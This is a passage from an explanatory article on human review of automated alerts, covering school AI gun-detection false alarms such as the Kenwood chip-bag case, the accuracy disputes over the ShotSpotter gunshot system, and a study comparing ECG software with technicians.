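The extra stage adds time. ZeroEyes says its alerts can go out as little as 3 to 5 seconds after detection, which leaves the reviewer little time to examine the image. District staff in Baltimore County needed up to two minutes in the case described below, but they may know things that a distant reviewer doesn't, such as when football practice ends or which students carry instruments.

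The word "verified" therefore means different things in the two systems. At ZeroEyes, it means a reviewer has decided to alert the police. Omnilert told CBS News Baltimore (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system*) that its staff had "verified" the image in the Maryland case and forwarded it to the district for assessment. A principal who hears that specialists have verified an image of a gun could easily think the decision has already been made.

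### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, was waiting with three friends for a ride home after football practice. He had finished eating Doritos and put the bag in his pocket, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation. The times below come from the district's timeline, except the dispatch time, which comes from the students' lawsuit as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

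| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

CBS News Baltimore reported that the alert was canceled after the police search, but according to the district's timeline, it was canceled 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The students say at least six police cars came and that officers, many with guns drawn, made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no gun. Allen later went into therapy and avoided the benches where he had been sitting.

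The police department had enough information to avoid sending officers. One of the three people who cancelled the alert was a police sergeant, and The Banner reports that ten of the alert's 15 recipients worked for the police. But the school's police officer phoned the precinct because it was after school hours, and nobody there connected the call with the cancelled alert. The first officer went to Kenwood responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

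The principal had opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's inspector general for education, who investigated the incident, found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the separate text announcing a cancellation. The principal told investigators about trying to reach the safety staff. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

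According to the students, the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot. If so, this made the mistake harder to correct, because Omnilert's notifications can include an alert's current status, but a screenshot doesn't update when that status changes.

UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, says the principal wrote in the message that the object "might not" be a weapon. If this second-hand account is right, that doubt had disappeared by the time officers responded.

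### What the inspector general found

The software reacted to more than the chip bag. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which was holding something near his hip or pocket. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the bag's lighting and other problems with the image. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

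The investigators found weaknesses that let staff pass a cancelled alert to the police as a possible live threat. The Bureau of AI blog post *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* describes this as a failure in delegating authority. Formally, the district had clearly given only its safety department the authority to validate or cancel an alert, but a principal who received an alert "for awareness" could still call a police officer. WMAR-2 News, a Baltimore television station, reports a related finding that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

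It would be dangerous to forbid principals to call the police. A principal who sees a student with a gun shouldn't have to wait for the central office, even if that office has just cancelled an alert, because people could be killed during the delay. A workable rule would have anyone who has seen a gun call the police at once, and anyone who has only the picture from the alert first find out what the reviewers decided. It would also have to cover cases where the safety staff can't be reached, which seems to have been the principal's problem at Kenwood.

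The district told investigators that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The inspector general couldn't verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. Bureau of AI and UA.News both report that the principal had received no training on Omnilert, but neither is a first-hand source, and the missing logs don't prove it.

The inspector general also investigated complaints that the software targeted students of colour, and found no bias. The Banner reported that this was because the software analyses moving objects and does not use race or gender. This rules out one kind of discrimination, but software that never classifies people by race can still make more mistakes about one group, for example if it identifies objects less accurately against darker skin. Checking for this would require comparing false positive rates between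 groups. ZeroEyes similarly overstates its case when it says its software carries no risk of bias because it does not use facial recognition or store biometric data.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. That question is about human judgement, so a finding about the software can't settle it. Duolingo's planted flags exposed a human bias of this kind, but one incident isn't enough to tell whether something similar happened at Kenwood.

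The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train senior school staff and police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and reminded school police officers of the after-hours procedure. Training helps, but people forget it, especially if they rarely need it. Switching to the app will probably have a more lasting effect if the app shows the cancellation on the alert itself.

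Baltimore County had another false alarm that month. The local news site Hoodline (2025), citing the television station WBAL, reports that police searched Parkville High School after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon. Reviewers who can't tell from an image whether an object is a gun may be right to send someone to look, even if the search finds nothing.

### Why a cancellation must reach everyone

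In the exam systems, a flag that a reviewer rejects usually goes no further. Review at Kenwood was supposed to work the same way, with police coming only if Omnilert's monitors and then the district's staff accepted the flag. But the alert had gone to 15 people before the district's staff finished their review. Any of those people could act on it, so a rejection by the official reviewers could stop the response only if everyone else learned of the rejection.

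Even when recipients are very reliable, sending alerts to more people makes it more likely that someone will miss a cancellation and call the police. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the county has 12 false positives a day. If each went to 15 people, as the Kenwood alert did, there would be 180 chances a day for this mistake. If it happened once in 50,000 chances, a rate invented for illustration, the county would get a police response to a cancelled alert about every nine months. With three recipients per alert, it would get one about every four years.

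People in the building need to know about a real gun as soon as possible. One compromise would be to send the alert first to the reviewers who can cancel it. Everyone else would receive it once a reviewer confirmed it, or after two minutes if the reviewers hadn't decided. Under this rule, the principal at Kenwood would probably never have received the alert, but in a real attack the shooting could be over before the two minutes were up.

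Dispatchers could also check an alert again before sending officers. *Omnilert Litigation*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends that they check its status and that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system. This would work even when someone has forwarded a screenshot, as long as the caller mentions that the report began with an Omnilert alert. The committee, which represents the students, also wants officers on their way to a school to be told when a call came from an AI alert. That might make them more cautious about drawing their guns, but it could also make them too relaxed when the gun is real.

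### The lawsuit over Kenwood

Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. The students allege unlawful searches, false imprisonment and negligence, and none of these claims has been tested in court. They want damages and an order stopping the county and its schools from using Omnilert until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. They accuse officials in the complaint of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*).

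According to the students, Omnilert's software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present, and the company's reviewers missed the mistake and forwarded the image. They also allege that the responding officers had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that one officer told the students "AI is not the best".

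Engel says that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the inspector general reported that the principal had not noticed it. If Engel is right, the principal knowingly rejected the reviewers' decision, and a clearer message would not have helped. The inspector general's account suggests that the problem was how Omnilert and the district communicated the cancellation.

Omnilert apologised for the fear the students had felt and said it would respond to the complaint in court. It told WMAR-2 News that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. It also said that everyone who received the alert had been told of the cancellation, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district and the police declined to comment on the suit.

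Both sides seem to agree that Omnilert's system sent the cancellation to the original recipients. The dispute is partly about whether sending it was enough. A system could require each recipient to acknowledge a cancellation and could phone those who don't.

*A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test of whether such companies are liable for false alarms. Omnilert can reasonably defend its first reviewer, who passed a doubtful image to a second reviewer whose job was to judge it. Its defence of the messages is weaker, since the layout made the cancellation easy to miss. But IBTimes UK reports that the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert approved an alert, so the district shares responsibility for how widely the image spread.

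### A clarinet in Florida

In December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a student's clarinet as a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The company's reviewers are supposed to confirm a weapon before they notify anyone, but they didn't catch the error. The school went into a "code red" lockdown and police responded. Unlike at Kenwood, no school official had a chance to cancel the alert first.

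The principal, Melissa Laudani, told parents that there had been no threat, but asked them to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". This suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a rifle. If so, the image may have resembled a gun closely enough to trigger the software and convince the reviewer, and studying it longer might not have helped. The reviewer would have needed other evidence, such as earlier footage of the student with the instrument or a call to the school.

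Software sends reviewers the images that look most like guns, so this kind of shared mistake is to be expected. A second reviewer reduces the risk only if they have more time or information than the first.

### The gun nobody flagged at Antioch

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old girl and wounded another student before killing himself. Omnilert's gun-detection system was running at the school but raised no alert, so human reviewers had nothing to confirm or cancel.

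Omnilert told Undark that the gun "was not brandished within the field of view of cameras running visual gun detection". Cameras were present at the location, and the company has since recommended turning on gun detection on every eligible camera where feasible, so some cameras at the school may have been recording without running gun detection.

A Nashville school district spokesman gave a different explanation, telling the local television station NewsChannel 5 that the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". The problem was coverage if no camera running the detection software saw the gun, but if one saw it from too far away, the software's sensitivity at that distance also mattered. Better reviewers would not have helped in either case.

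In May 2026, an injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. He alleges that Omnilert failed to disclose limits on camera placement, lighting and distance, and that it removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website after the shooting. The claims are unproven, though Omnilert's chief executive had acknowledged that the system "does not work perfectly all the time".

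Even a correct alert might not have stopped the shooting. If the gun first became visible as the student began to fire, a five-second review would have lasted for nearly a third of the attack, and police would still have had to reach the cafeteria. These cameras can help most when someone displays a gun well before using it.

Days after the shooting, the district installed Evolv scanners at Antioch's entrances. Such scanners can find hidden weapons but miss some. Evolv's scanners failed to stop a student who brought a hunting knife to a school in Utica, New York, in 2022 and later attacked a classmate. In a 2024 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, barred the company from making unsupported claims about its products.

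The three incidents went wrong at different stages:

| Stage | Antioch, January 2025 | Kenwood, October 2025 | Lawton Chiles, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Failed, according to Omnilert | Camera saw the object | Camera saw the object |
| Software | Raised no flag | Raised a false flag | Raised a false flag |
| Company reviewer | Had nothing to review | Passed the image on | Passed the image on |
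| School reviewer | Had nothing to review | Correctly cancelled the alert | Had no chance to cancel before the alert went out |
| Message | None sent | Principal missed the cancellation | Alert led to a lockdown |
| Dispatch | No alert before the shooting | Police responded to a cancelled alert | Police responded to a false alert |

### How many alerts involve real guns

The best figures come from the inspector general's investigation in Baltimore County. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts sent to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. If both figures describe the same flags, Omnilert forwarded 400 of every 10,000, and fewer than four required notifying the police.

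The students and some news reports overstate the problem when they say that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. As Matthews points out, some alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. A realistic toy pistol doesn't always require police, but software that flags one has done roughly what the district paid for. The figure also depends on the reviewers being right, because an alert about a real gun that they wrongly cancelled would count among the alerts that didn't need police.

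The alleged 90% score at Kenwood does not mean there was a 90% chance that Allen had a gun. If forwarded alerts often score that high, nearly all of those high-scoring alerts must be wrong or harmless. A reviewer who sees such a score without knowing how rarely alerts lead to a police call may trust the image too much.

The Banner reports that the district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, which is consistent with Engel's claim of 12 false positives a day. At that rate, Omnilert's staff would review about 300 software flags a day to forward 12. The district says the system uses more than 7,000 cameras, while the inspector general counted 9,500. With 9,500 cameras, each would produce a software flag about once a month and a forwarded alert less than once every two years. That rate is low for a camera that records all day, but guns in schools are so rare that almost none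 of the flags involve a real threat.

Principals and central staff may react differently to alerts because they see such different numbers of them. The same estimate of twelve alerts a day across 165 schools comes to about 27 a year for each school, while the central safety department sees more than 4,000. Its staff soon learn that most alerts are harmless. A principal who opens one every two weeks gets less practice and may find each one more alarming.

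The vendors have a reasonable case for accepting many false flags. If three people each spend two minutes per alert on 12 alerts a day, review takes about 72 minutes of the district's staff time. That is little time to spend to catch a gun, as long as a cancelled alert does no further harm. Julian Jones, a county councilman, said the school district and police had shown him examples in which Omnilert's information "helped prevent bad outcomes". Carder (2026) writes in a trade magazine article, *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, that an AI system in one district identified six real firearms.

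ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. ZeroEyes (2026) claims thousands of accurate firearm detections and notes that the US Department of Homeland Security has recognised its technology as an anti-terrorism product. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of false alerts, but Jacobs reports that the company has released little data on accuracy or false positives. The Florida district that pays it $250,000 would not say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat.

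Missed guns are even harder to count. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the detection algorithms work well scientifically but that nobody yet knows how well they work in real schools. A district could get a rough estimate of how many guns its system misses by having staff carry replicas past the cameras when the building is otherwise empty, after telling the police. The test would show which cameras detect nothing and how often reviewers wrongly cancel an alert. It would be most useful if some replicas were partly hidden or far from a camera, since a gun held up in good light is the easiest to detect.

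Maryland is running a two-year study of ways to detect weapons in its middle and high schools and report them quickly to the police. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) states that the published reports will leave out specific information about individual schools and school systems, which state law protects. Parents in Baltimore County therefore won't be able to learn from the study how often their own schools' alerts are wrong.

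## ShotSpotter: human review of gunshot alerts in under a minute

ShotSpotter is a network of street microphones that alerts police to gunfire. More than 170 American cities and towns have adopted it, according to the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency. Its operator, SoundThinking (called ShotSpotter until 2023), employs reviewers who listen to possible gunshots and decide within about a minute whether to alert the police. They have only a few seconds of sound to judge from, and as little time as the people who check images from school gun cameras.

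The company claims an accuracy of 97%. New York City's auditors found that police had confirmed a shooting for 13% of one month's alerts. The two figures measure different things, so both could be correct.

### From the microphone to the police

Gunshot systems typically need 15 to 20 sensors per square mile, according to the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Police Technology*. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. The source could be anywhere along a curve that fits this difference, and the arrival times at other microphones narrow it to a point. In a city, walls block and reflect the sound. An echo that travels an extra 34 metres arrives a tenth of a second late, which can shift the estimated position.

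Software then classifies the noise. ShotSpotter said in a court complaint that its software filters out likely fireworks and helicopters and sends the rest to reviewers. Max (2023), in *SoundThinking’s Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, objects that nobody outside the company knows how the software tells a nail gun from a pistol. He heads forensic science at the public defender's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, so he has a professional interest in challenging ShotSpotter evidence.

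The reviewer gets a recording that starts two seconds before the noise and ends four seconds after it. According to the New York City Comptroller's June 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, the reviewer also sees the shape of the sound wave, how many sensors picked it up, how well their signals line up, and which direction the sound came from.

In 2023, the Associated Press obtained the company's confidential guide for reviewers. It lists signs of gunfire, including the rhythm of the noise, a wave that looks like "a sideways Christmas tree" and "100% certainty" in the reviewer's mind. If the sound is compelling enough, it may override all the other signs. The reviewer then either publishes the alert to the police or dismisses the noise. In New York in June 2023, alerts went out an average of 43 seconds after the bang, including the time taken by the sensors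 and software.

Until 2011, local police and emergency dispatchers reviewed the alerts. Central reviewers hear far more gunfire than any one dispatcher would, but they are less likely to know that a street has a building site or that there is a firework display that evening.

### Training

The company likes to hire former soldiers and police officers, who know guns, and musicians, who it thinks have a better ear. According to the Associated Press, new reviewers listen to hundreds of recordings of gunfire and visit rifle ranges.

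Accounts of the length of training differ. Max cites a company witness who testified in 2017 that reviewers got two to six weeks of mentoring on the job, and job advertisements that asked for a year's experience, preferably in a call centre. SoundThinking describes a two-month certification course in which reviewers must detect gunfire with 99% accuracy. Training may have become longer since 2017. The 99% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the test also penalised trainees who mistook firecrackers for gunshots.

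### When reviewers overrule the software

Reviewers can change the software's classification in either direction. The company said in 2021 that reviewers agreed with the software more than 90% of the time. Max cites a letter to Chicago councillors with figures that seem to contradict this. Over eleven months of 2021, reviewers dismissed 648,332 sounds from Chicago and published 43,060. He takes this to mean that they rejected 94% of the software's gunfire classifications. But the figures would fit the company's claim if the software had already labelled most of the dismissed sounds as something other than gunfire and the reviewers agreed.

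At least some sounds that the software classifies as harmless reach a reviewer. In 2020, the software classified a noise in Chicago as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabelled it as a gunshot. Prosecutors used ShotSpotter data in charging Michael Williams with murdering a man in his car. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence.

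The reviewer may well have been right about the noise, since the case concerned a man who had been shot. If so, the reviewer caught a real gunshot that the software had misclassified, which someone who sees only flagged exams can't do. But a recording of a shot doesn't identify who fired it. SoundThinking denies that its technology was primarily responsible for Williams's time in jail.

It isn't clear that reviewers improve on the software overall. Geoffrey Morrison, a specialist in forensic voice recognition, and six other researchers compared human listeners with software at identifying voices, and every listener did worse than the software. Morrison told the Associated Press that he didn't know whether the same would be true of gunshots and that the company should test it. Tom Chittum, a company vice-president, replied that data from millions of incidents proved the value of human review.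 Max says the company has never put its reviewers through a large, independent error study like those scientists have done on fingerprint examiners.

Experts also told the Associated Press that the deadline could push reviewers towards calling a doubtful noise a gunshot. That seems plausible, because a missed shooting can leave a wounded victim without help, while a false alert usually takes up half an hour of police time. The guide's demand for complete certainty pushes reviewers the other way. The company could measure the net effect by mixing recordings of known gunshots and known firecrackers into the ordinary queue, much as Duolingo planted false flags, and giving some reviewers more time than others.

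### What officers found in Chicago and New York

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers every alert the city sent police to between January 2020 and May 2021. Of 50,176 alerts, 4,556 led to a report of a crime that probably involved a gun. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

The higher percentage may be fairer, because many of the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome may be duplicates. The city's records contained a similar number of ShotSpotter entries marked as duplicates (8,379), and the inspector general kept most or all of them. On the other hand, the 4,556 include some cases that don't confirm a shot, such as illegal possession of a handgun.

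Deborah Witzburg, the deputy inspector general, said the report was "not about technological accuracy", according to EFF (2021). SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* makes the same point and adds that the data were incomplete. This is a fair objection to treating 9% as the system's precision, but a weaker defence of the city's contract, because the inspector general concluded that the available data did not clearly show ShotSpotter's value to the police.

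The inspector general also found that officers sometimes cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. They did so in 10 of 72 sampled stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but were not filed under a particular alert. Only one of those ten stops led to an arrest. If traffic or building work causes repeated false alerts in a neighbourhood, officers may use those alerts to help justify stopping residents even on days when nobody has reported a shot.

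In New York, officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023:

| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

In the other months that the auditors sampled, the police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings. A witness, a video or an emergency call reporting a shooting could be enough to confirm it, even without a victim or a bullet casing. So for most of the unconfirmed alerts, officers apparently had no evidence of a shooting other than the alert.

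The New York Police Department objected that later investigation may confirm some of these shootings. The auditors replied that the department doesn't track how often this happens. The company also told Smart Cities Dive that the audit used the wrong metrics.

### Why the accuracy figures conflict

The company's 97% figure comes from Edgeworth Analytics, a firm it hired. According to Max, the firm counted possible errors reported by police clients and used the company's own conclusions about which were real. A false alert therefore counted as an error only if officers recognised it, someone told the company and the company agreed. The auditors in Chicago and New York instead counted the alerts for which police had evidence of a crime or a shooting.

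The two measures show little about how many alerts were for real gunfire. In an invented example, two cities each get 100 alerts, and officers in each city find evidence of gunfire for 13 of them and report one false alert to the company.

| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts caused by real gunfire | 80 | 30 |
| Accuracy by police complaints | 99% | 99% |
| Alerts with evidence of a shooting | 13% | 13% |
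| True precision | 80% | 30% |

Both cities get the same two scores, although the second city's alerts are wrong far more often.

The same contrast appeared in Chicago in 2020. The inspector general's monthly figures add up to 34,167 alerts, of which 3,242 (9.5%) led to a report of a probable gun crime. Max obtained a list of the 27 notices in which the city's police and emergency office asked the company to reclassify a sound that year. Even if all 27 concerned false alerts, counting only complaints as errors would give ShotSpotter an accuracy of 99.9%.

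The company's best argument is that officers often find nothing after a real shot. Revolvers don't eject casings, people pick casings up, and a bullet fired into the air may leave no trace officers can find in the dark. Critics argue most strongly that police have little reason to file a complaint each time they find nothing. Officers may not know whether an alert was false, and those who suspect it have other calls to answer. Precision in New York's June figures could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the unconfirmed alerts was real, to 95%, if all of them were, and the audit can't narrow this range.

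ShotSpotter also claims in its court complaint that people report fewer than one in five gunshots to 911, which would help explain why so many alerts lack supporting evidence. One source for such figures is a 2016 Brookings Institution paper, cited by the Chicago inspector general, which found that residents called about only 12.4% of shootings in Washington, DC. But the paper's count of shootings came from ShotSpotter data. If some of those alerts were for firecrackers, that would explain why nobody reported a shooting, so the paper can't show that uncorroborated alerts were real gunshots.

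A low false positive rate wouldn't show that the alerts were reliable either, because most loud bangs in a city aren't gunshots. Even if every alert published in Chicago during those eleven months of 2021 had been false, reviewers would have mistaken only about 6% of the harmless sounds they heard for gunshots.

A controlled test would be more informative. Researchers independent of the developer tested SECURES, another gunshot detector, in two Virginia cities by firing guns and setting off firecrackers, so they could count both misses and false alerts. ShotSpotter's own recent live-fire study did not measure false alerts. Max adds that the study took place in open areas on a quiet autumn night, with an unusually dense set of microphones, so the system may miss more gunshots in a noisy district with tall buildings.

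### Shots that never become alerts

ShotSpotter can miss a shot because the sensors don't detect it, the software filters it out, or a reviewer dismisses it. Under New York's contract, the last two are "false negatives" and the first is a "missed incident". The police usually learn of either kind of miss from a 911 call or a patrol, and the company counts it only after the police report it to them.

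The contract requires a score of at least 90%, calculated as

score = published alerts / (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

This resembles sensitivity, except that the numerator includes every alert, whether or not anyone fired a gun. In Manhattan in 2022, the monthly figures add up to 1,518 alerts, 156 missed incidents and 57 false negatives, for a score of 88%. If between 8% and 20% of those alerts were confirmed shootings, as in the months that the auditors sampled across the city, ShotSpotter would have alerted police to only 36% to 59% of all the shootings that police confirmed. That is far below 88%, though the range is rough because Manhattan's rate may have differed from the city's and some unconfirmed alerts were surely real.

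False alerts raise the contract score. In February 2022, the company published 105 alerts in Manhattan and had 30 known misses, for a score of 78%. If its reviewers had also published 165 firecrackers as gunshots that month, the score would have reached 90% without the company detecting any more shootings. Nothing in the audit suggests that the company raised its score this way. But the contract gives it a reason to publish doubtful sounds, because the formula has no penalty for false alerts and the company owes the city a credit worth two weeks' fees for any borough that falls short in two months of a quarter.

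The company blamed its Manhattan misses on noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and said it had moved and replaced sensors. All five boroughs scored above 90% in the first half of 2023. Other cities have also found misses. San Antonio, Texas, stopped using ShotSpotter in 2017 after identifying five shooting victims in the covered area whose shootings the system had not detected, according to Max.

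Neither city's auditors checked a sample of the sounds reviewers had dismissed. SoundThinking says it regularly monitors its reviewers' performance, which may include such checks, but a city can't judge the results unless the company shares them. Reviewers dismiss far more sounds than they approve. If 1% of the 648,332 sounds dismissed in Chicago were gunfire, reviewers rejected about 6,500 real shots in eleven months.

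Checking a random sample of the dismissed sounds would take little work, since 3,000 six-second clips add up to only five hours of audio. If careful listeners found no gunfire in the sample, the true share of gunfire among dismissed sounds would probably be below about 0.1%, or some 650 sounds in all. Listeners would sometimes disagree about what they heard, so the city should also compare the times and places of dismissed sounds with those of shootings it knows about from hospitals and 911 calls.

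Those calls may become less useful as a check. A 2020 study of St. Louis, also cited by the Chicago inspector general, found that 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the city installed ShotSpotter. Residents may have assumed that the microphones would report gunfire for them, which would make the city less likely to find out when the microphones missed it.

### What a minute allows

Fast review gets police to the scene sooner. In June 2023, New York police officers arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after receiving a ShotSpotter alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. If the 43 seconds before the alert are included, the advantage is 55 seconds plus the time a witness takes to call, which the police department says can be minutes.

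If reviewers took two minutes longer, police would lose the alert's whole time advantage whenever a witness called 911 within about a minute. But 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings that month had no 911 call. A slower alert would still have been useful in those cases, although anyone shot would have waited longer for help.

Longer reviews could also save police time. Officers spent about 427 hours in June on alerts that did not lead to a confirmed shooting, assuming one officer went to each. Reviewing all 940 alerts for one more minute each would have taken less than 16 hours in total, so avoiding 4% of the unconfirmed callouts would have saved more time than the extra review took. The savings would depend on how reviewers used the minute. Replaying the same six seconds might not help much, but a street camera or a 911 call could provide new evidence.

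A company could keep the fast alert and add a slower review later. A second reviewer, unaware of the first decision, could compare recordings from several microphones with whatever officers had found. A correction an hour later can't undo a stop or a search, but it could keep a false alert out of crime statistics and keep officers from using it as a reason for the next stop. If the second review needed sound beyond the original clip, it would have to happen fairly soon, because the sensors overwrite their recordings within hours or days.

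Trial evidence doesn't need to be ready in a minute, so courts have little reason to rely on the first reviewer's judgement. A slower review isn't necessarily more neutral, though. *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence*, an Associated Press investigation carried by KTVZ, reports that ShotSpotter employees can change the location or number of shots on request. SoundThinking says it would never fabricate evidence, and some of these changes may correct real mistakes. But an analyst who knows which answer would help the police is no longer an independent check, so the company should have someone who doesn't know listen first.

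## Remote heart monitoring: a case where software missed less than technicians

Heart monitoring is easier to check than gunshot detection because the full recording survives, and cardiologists can reread it to see what a reviewer missed. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, using recordings from patients who had worn heart recorders in daily life. The technicians who analysed the recordings missed a serious rhythm disturbance in about 44 of every 1,000 patients. Software working without technicians missed one in about 3 of every 1,000 patients, but raised more than twice as many false alarms.

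### From the electrodes to the doctor's report

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. An abnormal heart rhythm, or arrhythmia, may last only seconds and may not happen during a clinic visit, so doctors ask patients who faint or have palpitations to wear an ECG recorder for days or weeks. The heart beats 80,000 to 100,000 times a day, so a two-week recording contains more than a million beats.

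Software marks the beats and flags possible arrhythmias, and a technician then edits the result. The technicians in Johnson's study had to check every event the software flagged, relabel noise from faulty electrodes and look at the moments when patients reported symptoms. They also went through the rest of the recording, using heart-rate charts to help spot irregular stretches, so they could find events the software had missed, as Duolingo's proctors can. They also chose the episodes for the doctor's report.

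Other services give technicians a narrower job. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, the protocol of a screening trial, describes a service in which software picks out candidate findings and technicians classify them. The report then goes to researchers in Oxford, who do not reread the ECG.

Some findings are too urgent to wait for the final report. In *Impact of Emergent Physician Notifications from Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry*, a trial of wearable monitors made by Philips, a pause in the heartbeat had to last 10 seconds to trigger an urgent call to the doctor. The researchers admit that most doctors would want to hear about shorter pauses, but they chose a high threshold to limit calls to the patients most likely to need treatment. The urgent notifications led to unscheduled contact with a doctor or other provider in 85% of cases.

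### How the researchers compared software with technicians

Johnson and colleagues used recordings from 14,606 patients in the United States, who wore a heart monitor for an average of 14 days between 2016 and 2019. In their ordinary work, 167 certified technicians had already analysed the recordings using older software that compared the shapes of heartbeats. The researchers then ran DeepRhythmAI, a newer program based on neural networks, on the same recordings. Its developers had not trained it on any of these recordings.

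Nobody could reread 211,010 days of ECG, so a program searched randomly chosen recordings for arrhythmias that the software, the technicians or both had marked. It cut out 34-second strips, which went to 17 panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists. The experts labelled 5,235 strips beat by beat, first alone and then by agreement, without knowing why a strip had been chosen. The strips showed where DeepRhythmAI had marked each heartbeat, so their labels weren't wholly independent of the software. However, the experts could correct the marks and had to classify each beat themselves.

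Five kinds of arrhythmia counted as critical. Sensitivity here means the share of these diagnoses that the software and the technicians each made, and a diagnosis counted as missed only if every episode in the recording went unnoticed.

| Critical arrhythmia | Sensitivity: software | Sensitivity: technicians | Precision: software | Precision: technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation (irregular rhythm from the upper chambers), 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
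| Other fast rhythm from above the lower chambers, 30 seconds or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Fast rhythm from the lower chambers (ventricular tachycardia), 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Complete heart block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
| Average | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The software raised 12 false alarms per 1,000 days of recording, and the technicians raised 5. For two-week recordings, that is about one false alarm in every six recordings for the software and one in every 14 for the technicians. Over 1,000 such recordings, the software would raise about 100 more false alarms and miss about 40 fewer patients, or two to three extra false alarms for each additional diagnosis. A cardiologist who can dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two would probably accept that.

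The average does not show the software's weakness on ventricular tachycardia, which can be life-threatening. Nearly three in four of its flags for this rhythm were wrong. On a standard score that weights sensitivity and precision equally, the technicians did better on this rhythm (66.0 against 42.6), though the two were almost level overall. Part of the software's advantage may therefore come from a lower threshold for flagging. But it also found far more of the fast rhythms in the second row at similar precision, which a lower threshold alone would not explain.

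The choice to favour sensitivity was deliberate. In a blog post about the study, Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues (2025) explain that a missed arrhythmia may never be discovered, whereas the cardiologist who receives the report can correct a false alarm.

The comparison excluded arrhythmias that both the software and the technicians missed, because the search program looked only for episodes that at least one of them had marked. This would matter little if their misses were unrelated. The published rates imply about 225 critical diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and in that case fewer than one more per 1,000 patients would have been missed by both. The number could be higher if the same noisy signals caused both to miss arrhythmias.

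### Who paid for the study

Medicalgorithmics, a Polish company, makes DeepRhythmAI and the recorder the patients wore. It supplied the technology, prepared the data, provided statistical analyses and paid Johnson consulting fees. Its staff wrote the program that selected the strips, and one of them did the analysis with Johnson, who also sat on one of the expert panels. Johnson's main funding came from Swedish research bodies, and the study's steering group met without company employees.

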